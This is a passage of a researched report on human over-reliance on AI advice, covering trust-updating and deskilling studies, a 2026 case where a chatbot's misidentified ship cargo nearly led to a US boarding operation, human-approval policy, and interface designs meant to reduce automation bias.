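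An eye-tracking study described by Sánchez suggests AI can make people search less effectively even in a short test. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so it can't show how attention changes over months of nearly faultless prompts.

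A person who only monitors an automated system can lose track of what is happening, and eventually lose the skill to do the task, so they perform badly when the system fails and they have to take over. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. A commonly cited example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft.

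A doctor who reads an assistant's daily summaries instead of a patient's record can lose track of the patient's condition. If one summary leaves out an abnormal kidney test, she has no knowledge of her own to check it against. If she had been reading the record, she might have remembered that a colleague ordered the test. She can catch up on this patient by reading the record, but a lost skill takes longer to rebuild.

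### How people update their trust

Someone who sees an assistant succeed or fail should revise their estimate of its accuracy. A standard formula treats the starting estimate as if it came from a number of imagined earlier answers:

new estimate = (w·b + k) ÷ (w + n)

Here *b* is the starting estimate, *w* is the weight it gets, measured in imagined answers, and *k* is the number of right answers among *n* real ones. A user who expects 70 per cent accuracy and gives that estimate the weight of ten answers acts as if she had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. If the assistant then gets only three of ten real answers right, her estimate should fall to 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent.

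In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as this formula requires. At that rate, the user in the example would still expect about 60 per cent accuracy, twice what she had observed.

In their experiment, 240 US adults did three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to a simulated assistant with scripted answers. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

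Participants carried some of their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher, or about four by a second statistical method. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted that first estimate, but apparently only because it had shaped what participants believed. Their trust was partly in the assistant as a whole, which Lee and See call low specificity.

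Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard. This seems too strict for a real assistant, because the same model performs all the tasks and failure at one can be evidence about the others. How much trust or distrust a user should carry from one task to another depends on how closely the assistant's accuracy on the two is related, which users rarely know.

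These beliefs affected what people did. In a model that included both factors, a ten-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy went with roughly 21 per cent higher odds of letting it answer, while ten points more self-confidence went with roughly 14 per cent lower odds. People who were generally inclined to trust automation or knew more about AI started with higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy. Participants decided whether to let the assistant answer before seeing its reply, so the experiment didn't test whether they could spot a mistake in it.

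At work, people often don't find out whether an answer was correct. If a doctor assumes that an assistant's answers are correct unless she notices an error, the errors she misses will increase her trust. For example, if the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and she notices one in five of its errors, it will seem 99 per cent accurate to her. She may then check less, notice fewer errors and trust it even more.

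### Failures on easy and hard tasks

A language model can fail at something most people find easy and succeed at something they find hard. Researchers call this a *jagged frontier*. A doctor who sees a colleague get simple arithmetic wrong has reason to doubt that colleague's statistics. People might make the same inference about an AI system, even though it may be wrong.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

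Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they would write themselves, and receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The experiment set a random price each time, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This rule gives people a reason to bid what they think the chance is worth.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that would match the observed success rate |
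|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the 50-cent reward multiplied by the share of successes. Participants who saw more failures bid only 6 cents less, while the calculated value fell by 20 cents. This resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, but the bids may also reflect participants' dislike of risk or doubts about their ability to write good instructions.

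Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones (averages of $0.23 and $0.25), but they did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. The pattern in this experiment was fairly easy to notice because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. A doctor sees an assistant's errors scattered among different patients and questions, which makes any pattern harder to learn. The main comparison also averaged bids across diagrams of varying difficulty, so it doesn't show whether people learned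 to use the tool only where it worked.

### Whether an apology should restore trust

After an error, an assistant may apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to be more careful. Neither of these experiments tested such replies, which are useful only if they help the user judge the next answer.

A user learns very little from an apology alone, because a model can produce the same apology whether or not it will repeat the mistake. If the apology persuades her to keep relying on the assistant, that reliance is justified when the error was rare but not when the assistant has become worse. In experiments by de Visser and colleagues, human-like attempts to repair trust helped to sustain it even when an adviser's advice was becoming less reliable, so an effective repair isn't necessarily desirable.

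When an assistant explains an error, the explanation is more useful if the user can check it. For example, if the assistant says "I used the weight recorded in March, but the patient has since lost 12 kilograms", a doctor can find the mistake and look for others that depend on the old weight. But a plausible explanation may not describe the real cause. Even a true explanation justifies renewed trust only if someone has fixed the cause or the user now knows when to expect the error.

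Researchers could test an attempt to repair trust by continuing to give people both right and wrong advice afterward. If people accept more of both, the attempt has made them more compliant but no better at judging the advice.

### Skill when the AI is switched off

People can lose a skill when a machine does part of their work, which researchers call *deskilling*. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this in doctors who examine the large bowel with a camera. The doctors' AI tool, which was not conversational, marked possible growths on the screen during the examination.

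Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 as part of a trial, using it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

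| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Such a fall would also distort estimates of how much an AI helps. If a hospital compared detection with and without the tool only after its introduction, the tool would appear to raise detection by about three points. Yet detection with the tool was about three points lower than the doctors had achieved before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

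The low detection rate with AI is another reason to doubt that deskilling is the explanation. Earlier trials found that such tools increased detection by about eight points on average, so something may have lowered detection in both groups. The number of examinations nearly doubled after the tool arrived, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors averaging 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

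Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a lower detection rate after AI exposure. But they could not measure how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and the centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. Those falls may be partly due to chance, because an unusually high rate tends to be followed by one closer to average. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

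In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors had shifted their skill to other tasks. If a tool reliably finds growths, doctors may spend less effort searching each image and more on exposing the whole bowel or deciding what a growth is. This is harmless while the tool works, but unsafe if nobody keeps up the ability to search without it. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI, and suggest that the doctors were waiting for its marks. A doctor with that habit might keep waiting when the tool is off.

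### What happened after removal in Norway

Once an AI tool is gone, people should take longer to regain a lost skill than to drop a habit of waiting for its prompts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers measured the share in which they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

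| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first period and the last, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill. Three of the experienced doctors did better afterwards and three did worse.

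The result doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them also performed very few examinations after the tool was removed. The experienced doctors may have had little to lose, since the tool had not improved their results.

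*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, as doctors would if their hospital's system were down for an afternoon, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, but even a temporary loss of skill would matter to a patient examined during an outage.

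In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection of adenomas did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. Over three years, however, the effect of the tool is hard to separate from that of ordinary experience.

### Whether the same could happen with language models

The colonoscopy studies concern one visual task, but a chat assistant can take over other parts of a doctor's work. A doctor using a detection tool still sees the bowel for herself. If she asks an assistant for possible diagnoses before thinking of any, she skips a step she would have to do without it. Regular use could therefore give her less practice in forming hypotheses and choosing questions. An assistant could also teach her if she attempts a diagnosis first and then compares it with a well-reasoned reply.

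The experiments with language models described earlier mostly measured decisions people made while the assistant was available. For example, when Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a wrong answer, this didn't show that they had become worse at solving such problems alone. Sánchez searched for studies of doctors' unaided performance after using AI, including language models, and found only the Polish study. His review doesn't include the Norwegian trial, so it may have missed other evidence too.

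A direct test would randomly give some doctors an assistant for several months and measure how well both groups diagnose new cases without it. Testing them during those months and again some weeks after the assistant is removed would help distinguish a temporary habit from a lasting loss of skill. Researchers would also need to test newly qualified doctors separately, because those who always start with the assistant's answer may never develop a skill that an experienced doctor could lose. Comparing their performance before and after would not show this as a decline.

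## How an error in a chat becomes an organisation's decision

In most of the experiments described so far, the person who saw an AI's advice also made the decision. But in a hospital or an intelligence agency, an assistant's answer often reaches other people as a note or report. They usually don't see the conversation, so they can't tell what the user asked, how tentative the answer was or whether anyone checked it.

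### How an answer gains authority

*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and how someone produced it. A claim can lose its provenance even when everyone who handles it acts sensibly. Suppose a patient on penicillin develops a rash and a junior doctor asks an AI assistant what caused it.

| Document | Wording | What its reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's reply | "This may be a penicillin allergy, though a virus could also cause it" | Whether the doctor described the rash fully |
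| Doctor's note | "Rash, likely penicillin allergy" | The other explanation, and the assistant's part in the diagnosis |
| Discharge letter | "Penicillin allergy" | Any doubt |
| Family doctor's record | A warning whenever someone prescribes penicillin | Who made the diagnosis, and on what evidence |

A surgeon who sees the warning a year later can't tell whether it was based on an allergy test. She may choose a less effective antibiotic because of a possibility the assistant mentioned once.

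An official format adds authority to a document because people associate it with careful work. When a formal assessment took a specialist a day to write, the document was some evidence of that effort. A language model can produce a document in the same format within seconds, but readers may still treat the format as a sign of effort.

*VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns* describes a January 2026 memorandum from the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. The department had authorised two AI chat systems for use with patients' health information but had no formal system for tracking whether they put patients at risk. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, the concerns included misinformation in medical records. The memorandum identified a potential risk but did not measure how often it harmed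 anyone.

Later readers may also assume that an earlier reader has checked the claim. Suppose three officials review a report containing an error. Each opens the original sources only one time in five, assuming that the others have probably done so. An official who opens them finds the error half the time, so each has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and all three miss it about 73 per cent of the time. One official who always opened the sources would miss it 50 per cent of the time. It would take seven of the less careful reviewers to do better than that one official, even if their chances of finding the error were independent.

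Copies of a claim can also look like confirmation of it. If a second analyst repeats the first report without naming it, a commander may count two sources when there is only one.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how a chatbot's error reached the US military. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the military that wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

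Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, supplied by Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, into a chatbot. The system combined public information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the error and stopped the operation.

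The public evidence for this account is thin and comes from unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four for the move to intercept the ship but only two for the preparations to board it. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, did not immediately answer questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

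The intelligence report itself is not public, so the middle column of this table is partly inference.

| Step | Information probably lost | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst received intelligence about the manifest | The manifest's exact wording, if the analyst had only a summary | Read the manifest or ask the staff in Hawaii about it |
| The chatbot identified the cargo | Which source supported the identification, and what else the cargo might be | Look up the listed goods and ask a specialist in nuclear equipment |
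| The analyst used AI to write the report | The question, the chatbot's reply and any doubts in it | Trace each statement to evidence that the chatbot had not written |
| The report circulated | The chatbot's part in identifying the cargo | Ask the analyst what evidence supported the identification |
| Forces prepared to board | Time to reconsider | Examine the underlying intelligence, as officials eventually did |

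The error was probably easiest to catch at the second step. One analyst knew of the claim, and a question to a specialist might have settled it. By the last step, officials had to overturn a conclusion after aircraft had already taken off because of it. They seem to have learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report did not make it obvious.

News accounts differ on how the chatbot got its material, which affects what the analyst could have checked. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave the chatbot both the secret and the public information. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says the chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence held by the government. If the analyst supplied the material, they could have compared it with the answer, but if the chatbot found it, they may never have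 read the intercepts on which the answer depended.

The accounts also differ on who found the error. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while the others mention only officials. If specialists found it, spotting it may have required their knowledge. Otherwise, opening the original intelligence may have been enough.

These outlets all retold the same story, and some details changed in the retelling. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* mentions "nuclear arms on board", but the intelligence report was about components. A claim can become exaggerated in this way whether or not AI rewrites it.

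#### What AI may have changed

In 1993, before chatbots existed, faulty intelligence led the United States to accuse the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The 2026 incident therefore can't show that AI has made such mistakes more common.

AI may allow analysts to make more mistakes, and faster. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN, according to Ynetnews, that the technology had increased the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly. They also thought that younger analysts, who were used to the tools, might trust them too readily. Defense One (2026) quotes a related warning that experienced analysts may lose the incentive to use the intuitive strategies that help them identify rare exceptions. These are informed opinions, not measurements of error rates before and after the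 tools arrived.

Even rare errors matter when an assistant is used heavily. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. A serious error that occurred once in a million prompts would have happened tens of times. Most prompts probably concern routine work, so few such errors would reach an operation, but each organisation needs some way to find those that might.

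The cancelled operation shows that a late human check can work, but a single case can't show how often such checks succeed. One of CNN's sources described similar hallucinations elsewhere in the intelligence community but gave no number. Any count of AI errors will miss mistaken reports that nobody traces to a chatbot.

Intelligence professionals had published warnings well before the incident. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in a CIA journal, advised caution about how quickly and thoroughly agencies adopted generative AI for important analysis, and warned that depending on it too much could make them vulnerable. Clark (2025), a statistician who had served as an intelligence officer in special operations units, raised the subject again in *The Dangers of Overreliance*.

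### The strike on a school in Minab

During the same war, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence about this strike and the ship incident. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the US strike. They asked for inspectors general to investigate the two incidents and any similar undisclosed failures. The letter relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

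The US military reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in operations against leaders in Iran as part of the wider campaign (Desmarais, 2026, Euronews). Other reports say that Maven, a Pentagon system that combines satellite images and other intelligence, ran Claude and suggested targets. These reports do not establish that Maven suggested the school as a target. Even if it did, investigators would have to find out whether the people who approved the strike had evidence that the building was a school, and whether the AI's suggestion led them to overlook that evidence.

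Outdated data would also be a different fault from the one in the ship incident. A chatbot that misidentifies cargo introduces a new error, whereas an old map entry may have been correct when someone made it. A planner working from an outdated paper list could make the same mistake. The missing provenance would be the date someone last confirmed what the building was, and the obvious check would be a recent image.

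AI could make that check less likely by producing more targets than people can review. For example, a hypothetical team with eight hours to review 20 proposed targets can spend 24 minutes on each. If software raises the number to 200, the same team has only 2.4 minutes for each. Whether anything like this happened in Iran is unknown.

Some of the relevant evidence is secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's watchdog, lists a classified February 2026 evaluation of how the agency that analyses satellite imagery had integrated Maven. The Intercept (2026) describes an official report on cuts to Pentagon staff and funding for reducing civilian harm. Military officials said the cuts made it harder to prevent or respond to such harm, and according to the report, the responsible centre lacked a data platform for tracking incidents. This is evidence about the military's ability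 to find and learn from mistakes, but it does not show what caused the Minab strike.

### An older example from Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries use radar and software to identify and shoot down missiles and aircraft, and in both cases the system classified a friendly jet as a missile.

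The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system's criteria for recognising a missile aimed at its radar were too broad. The crew operating it had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms, and they lacked communications equipment that would have told them more about nearby aircraft.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that the Patriots defended. If the system had misclassified an aircraft as a ballistic missile on one mission in 4,600, it would have produced about as many false missiles as real ones.

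The Patriot crew knew that a computer had classified the target, but they had little time or information to question the classification. In the ship incident, the people who received the intelligence report probably had much more time, since a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, but they may not have known that the report relied on a computer's conclusion. A rule requiring human approval would apply equally to both situations, but they need different remedies. The Patriot crew needed better software, training and information from other radars, while the readers of the report needed to know how the analyst had identified the cargo.

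### What human approval achieves

An approval step gives someone the authority to stop an action and makes them accountable for it, but it does not equip them to recognise a false claim. To recognise one and act on it, the approver needs evidence beyond the AI's account, the knowledge to interpret that evidence, enough time and a realistic option to refuse.

Approval can even mislead the next reader. Suppose 900 of 1,000 intelligence reports are right. One approver reads only the finished reports, and another also checks their sources. The approval rates in this example are invented.

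| Approver | Right reports approved | Wrong reports approved | Chance that an approved report is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the report | 882 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 90.3% |
| Also checks the sources | 855 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 96.6% |

Each report has a 90 per cent chance of being right before either approver sees it. The first approver's signature raises that chance by only 0.3 percentage points, because the first approver is almost as likely to sign a wrong report as a right one. The second approver's signature is much better evidence that a report is right, but the second approver also holds back 45 right reports, compared with 18 for the first, and in a war some of those delays could lead to deaths.

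#### The Pentagon's case for speed

US officials argue that AI can help commanders decide sooner what to strike and where to move forces, and that the country must not fall behind China. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to accelerate the military's use of AI. According to Hindustan Times, it would give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models at every level of classification. One official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

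The argument is strongest where a slow answer is useless. A crew facing an incoming missile can't wait for a committee to decide, and a commander who always demanded more evidence would sometimes let a real weapons shipment through. The argument is weaker for a ship at sea, where spending an hour on the manifest may do very little harm. Four days may be enough to install a model and run automated tests, but they leave little time to learn how analysts respond when the model is wrong. Joint Activity Testing, described earlier, requires people to work through cases where the AI fails.

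Rapid adoption also makes common rules harder to maintain. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government used different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Decentralised adoption lets units find useful applications that a central office might miss, but a reader in one command can't know what checks a report from another has passed.

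The senators criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 presidential directive on AI in national security. They also objected to a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats governance requirements as obstacles. According to Gulf News, they want professional standards to ensure that no intelligence report in circulation contains an AI-generated error. No procedure can rule out every error, whether by AI or by human analysts. A workable standard would have to specify how much checking a claim needs before someone acts on it, and require more for a claim that could lead to conflict with a nuclear power.

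#### US policy on human judgement

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, addresses a different danger. Its 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

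A rule that only people may order the use of force would not have prevented the ship incident. A chatbot that reads a cargo list is not a weapon system, and people made every decision, from sending the report to preparing the boarding party, but they based their judgement on a false report.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with the approver's judgement more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override its output, and stop the system or decide not to use it. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

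Awareness may not protect them much. Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had received 20 hours of training on language models, yet wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The second check will add little, though, if both people look only at the same poor image.

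These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The Act would not have covered the ship incident even if an EU country had been involved, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It may also not cover some everyday use in hospitals. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for, so Article 14 may not apply when a doctor asks a general-purpose assistant about a drug.

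### Who answers for the error

After an accident, investigators usually find someone who could have stopped it. That person may have acted last but had the least chance of finding the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person closest to the accident takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

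In the ship incident, the analyst chose to use a chatbot and could probably have checked its answer. A commander could have asked what evidence supported the report, but might reasonably have expected the analyst to have checked it. The boarding party could do almost nothing to verify the cargo before they arrived. If the operation had gone ahead and someone had fired, a court or the public might still have judged the boarding party first, because they would have been holding the weapons.

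Safety investigators sometimes use a *substitution test*, asking whether a similarly qualified person would have acted differently in the same situation. If 95 out of 100 competent officials would approve a false report given ten minutes and no access to its sources, punishing one of them would do little to prevent the next error, because a replacement would be almost as likely to make it. An official is more to blame for approving the report if nearly all the others would have opened the source and found the mistake.

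The organisation also affects the result when it chooses the tool, the deadline, the number of reports each person handles and whether readers can see the sources. Parasuraman and Riley use the term *abuse* for automation that managers introduce without regard for human performance, and it applies when those choices make checking impossible. Adding a signature box or a warning to verify all output doesn't transfer responsibility for those choices to staff.

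It still makes sense to name one person who answers for a decision, because if the developer, the analyst, the reviewer and the commander share responsibility, each may leave the checking to somebody else. RAND's proposal to give each AI system one documented human owner addresses this problem, but the owner needs the power to delay or withdraw the system. In the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their errors, so responsibility alone may not make people check more.

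A fair investigation also needs evidence of what each person could have known. It should establish what the analyst asked, what the assistant answered, which sources were open and what the next reader received. According to TechRadar, it is unclear whether the analyst in the ship incident knew that the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. If nobody kept the conversation, investigators may not be able to tell whether the analyst ignored a warning in the reply or received a confidently worded answer with no sign of the error.

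## Workflows, interfaces and training meant to reduce these failures

Most of the failures described so far happen while the person is questioning the assistant, reading its answers and judging them, so requiring a sign-off on the final decision comes too late to prevent them. Researchers have therefore tried to change those earlier stages. All of their remedies have drawbacks, usually that they take extra time, and some reduce one kind of error but risk another.

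### Committing to a judgment first

In one workflow, a doctor reads the case and writes down her likely diagnoses and next steps before she opens the assistant. She then reads its answer and keeps or changes her own. Having her own answer to compare with the assistant's should protect her against anchoring on its first suggestion.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order against its reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI could also compare the two sets of diagnoses and criticise each one. Graders who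 did not know which group each doctor was in scored the results.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors who saw the AI first scored about 3 points higher than those who answered first, but this difference could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

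Committing first may still be useful despite this result. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than doctors without it, so a doctor who anchored on its answer usually benefited. Committing first should help when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors, and their main results are averages over all cases. Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and committing first makes doctors 3 points less accurate when it is right. They would have to become 27 points more accurate when it is wrong to break even. Committing first is therefore easier to justify where the assistant's errors do far more harm than its right answers do good.

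The trial also exposed a problem with giving the AI the doctor's own answers along with the case, as the second group did. The AI seems to have anchored on those answers despite instructions not to. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it was given them, and 3 per cent when it was not. A doctor is therefore more likely to get an independent second opinion if she leaves her answer out of the first message.

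After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors in the second group improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone. Everett and colleagues credit the custom design for much of the benefit, because ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped doctors on the same cases in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. But 32 per cent of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in this one, so experience may also explain part of the difference.

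Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first added only about a minute and a half to cases that took 10 to 12 minutes.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Interfaces can also interrupt quick, intuitive judgments at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, did this with *cognitive forcing functions*, adapted from medical practices such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The aim was to reduce over-reliance on AI, especially among people who treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent without examining the explanation's content.

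The experiment took place before chat assistants became common and used a simulated AI. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The researchers tested three ways of making people think:

- Participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
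- Participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with interfaces that showed a suggestion and explanation at once. But participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

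People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a doctor who dislikes a hospital's slow, demanding assistant may use a faster one on her phone. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most from the designs, which may therefore do less for those who most need help. A 30-second wait per decision would add 50 minutes to the day of someone who makes 100 decisions, and most of that time would be spent on advice that was right.

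Everett and colleagues later tested the second design with doctors using a language model and found no overall advantage. The task may explain why their result differs from that of Buçinca and colleagues, who looked specifically at what happened when the AI was wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, cite research suggesting that forcing functions can also lead people to reject good advice, and argue for interventions that appear only when someone seems to be relying too much on the AI.

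### Assistants that question the user

A conversation can also create the pause by making the user defend a judgment. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes Deliberative AI, an assistant that identifies and discusses where its view differs from the user's and can change its own suggestion. Having to address a specific disagreement is meant to keep the user from blindly accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestion.

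The researchers tested this kind of discussion on graduate admissions decisions. A person might rate an applicant's chances highly because of strong references, while the assistant gives more weight to weak grades. They would then discuss the grades and references separately instead of arguing over whether to admit the applicant. The study was exploratory. Its results suggest that this approach could improve accuracy and make reliance on the assistant more appropriate, but they don't establish that doctors or analysts would benefit.

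Novices in Bo's study improved with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, however, people resisted wrong predictions least often when they could discuss them freely with GPT-4. A fluent assistant can persuade people to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

A simpler approach is to instruct the assistant to argue against whatever the user believes. This may counter sycophancy, but the objection is not evidence that the user is wrong, because the assistant would object either way. The assistant's reasons can still be useful if they point to facts the user can check. For example, an intelligence analyst who suspects a factory makes weapon parts could ask the assistant what she would expect to find if the factory made aircraft parts instead, and then look for it.

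#### Helping a decision to form

An assistant can also support people's reasoning without giving them a recommendation to accept or reject. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared recommendations with *continuous support*, which gives pilots relevant information throughout the decision. The 32 professional pilots in the study had to decide where to land when they could not continue to their destination. The system they used was not a chat assistant.

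If fog closes the destination airport, a recommendation gives the crew another airport, and they have to work backwards to judge whether it is suitable. With continuous support, they can already see which nearby airports have usable runways and acceptable weather, so they can reason forwards from the situation. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. Pilots decided faster when they had both this support and recommendations, although their forward reasoning could be disrupted.

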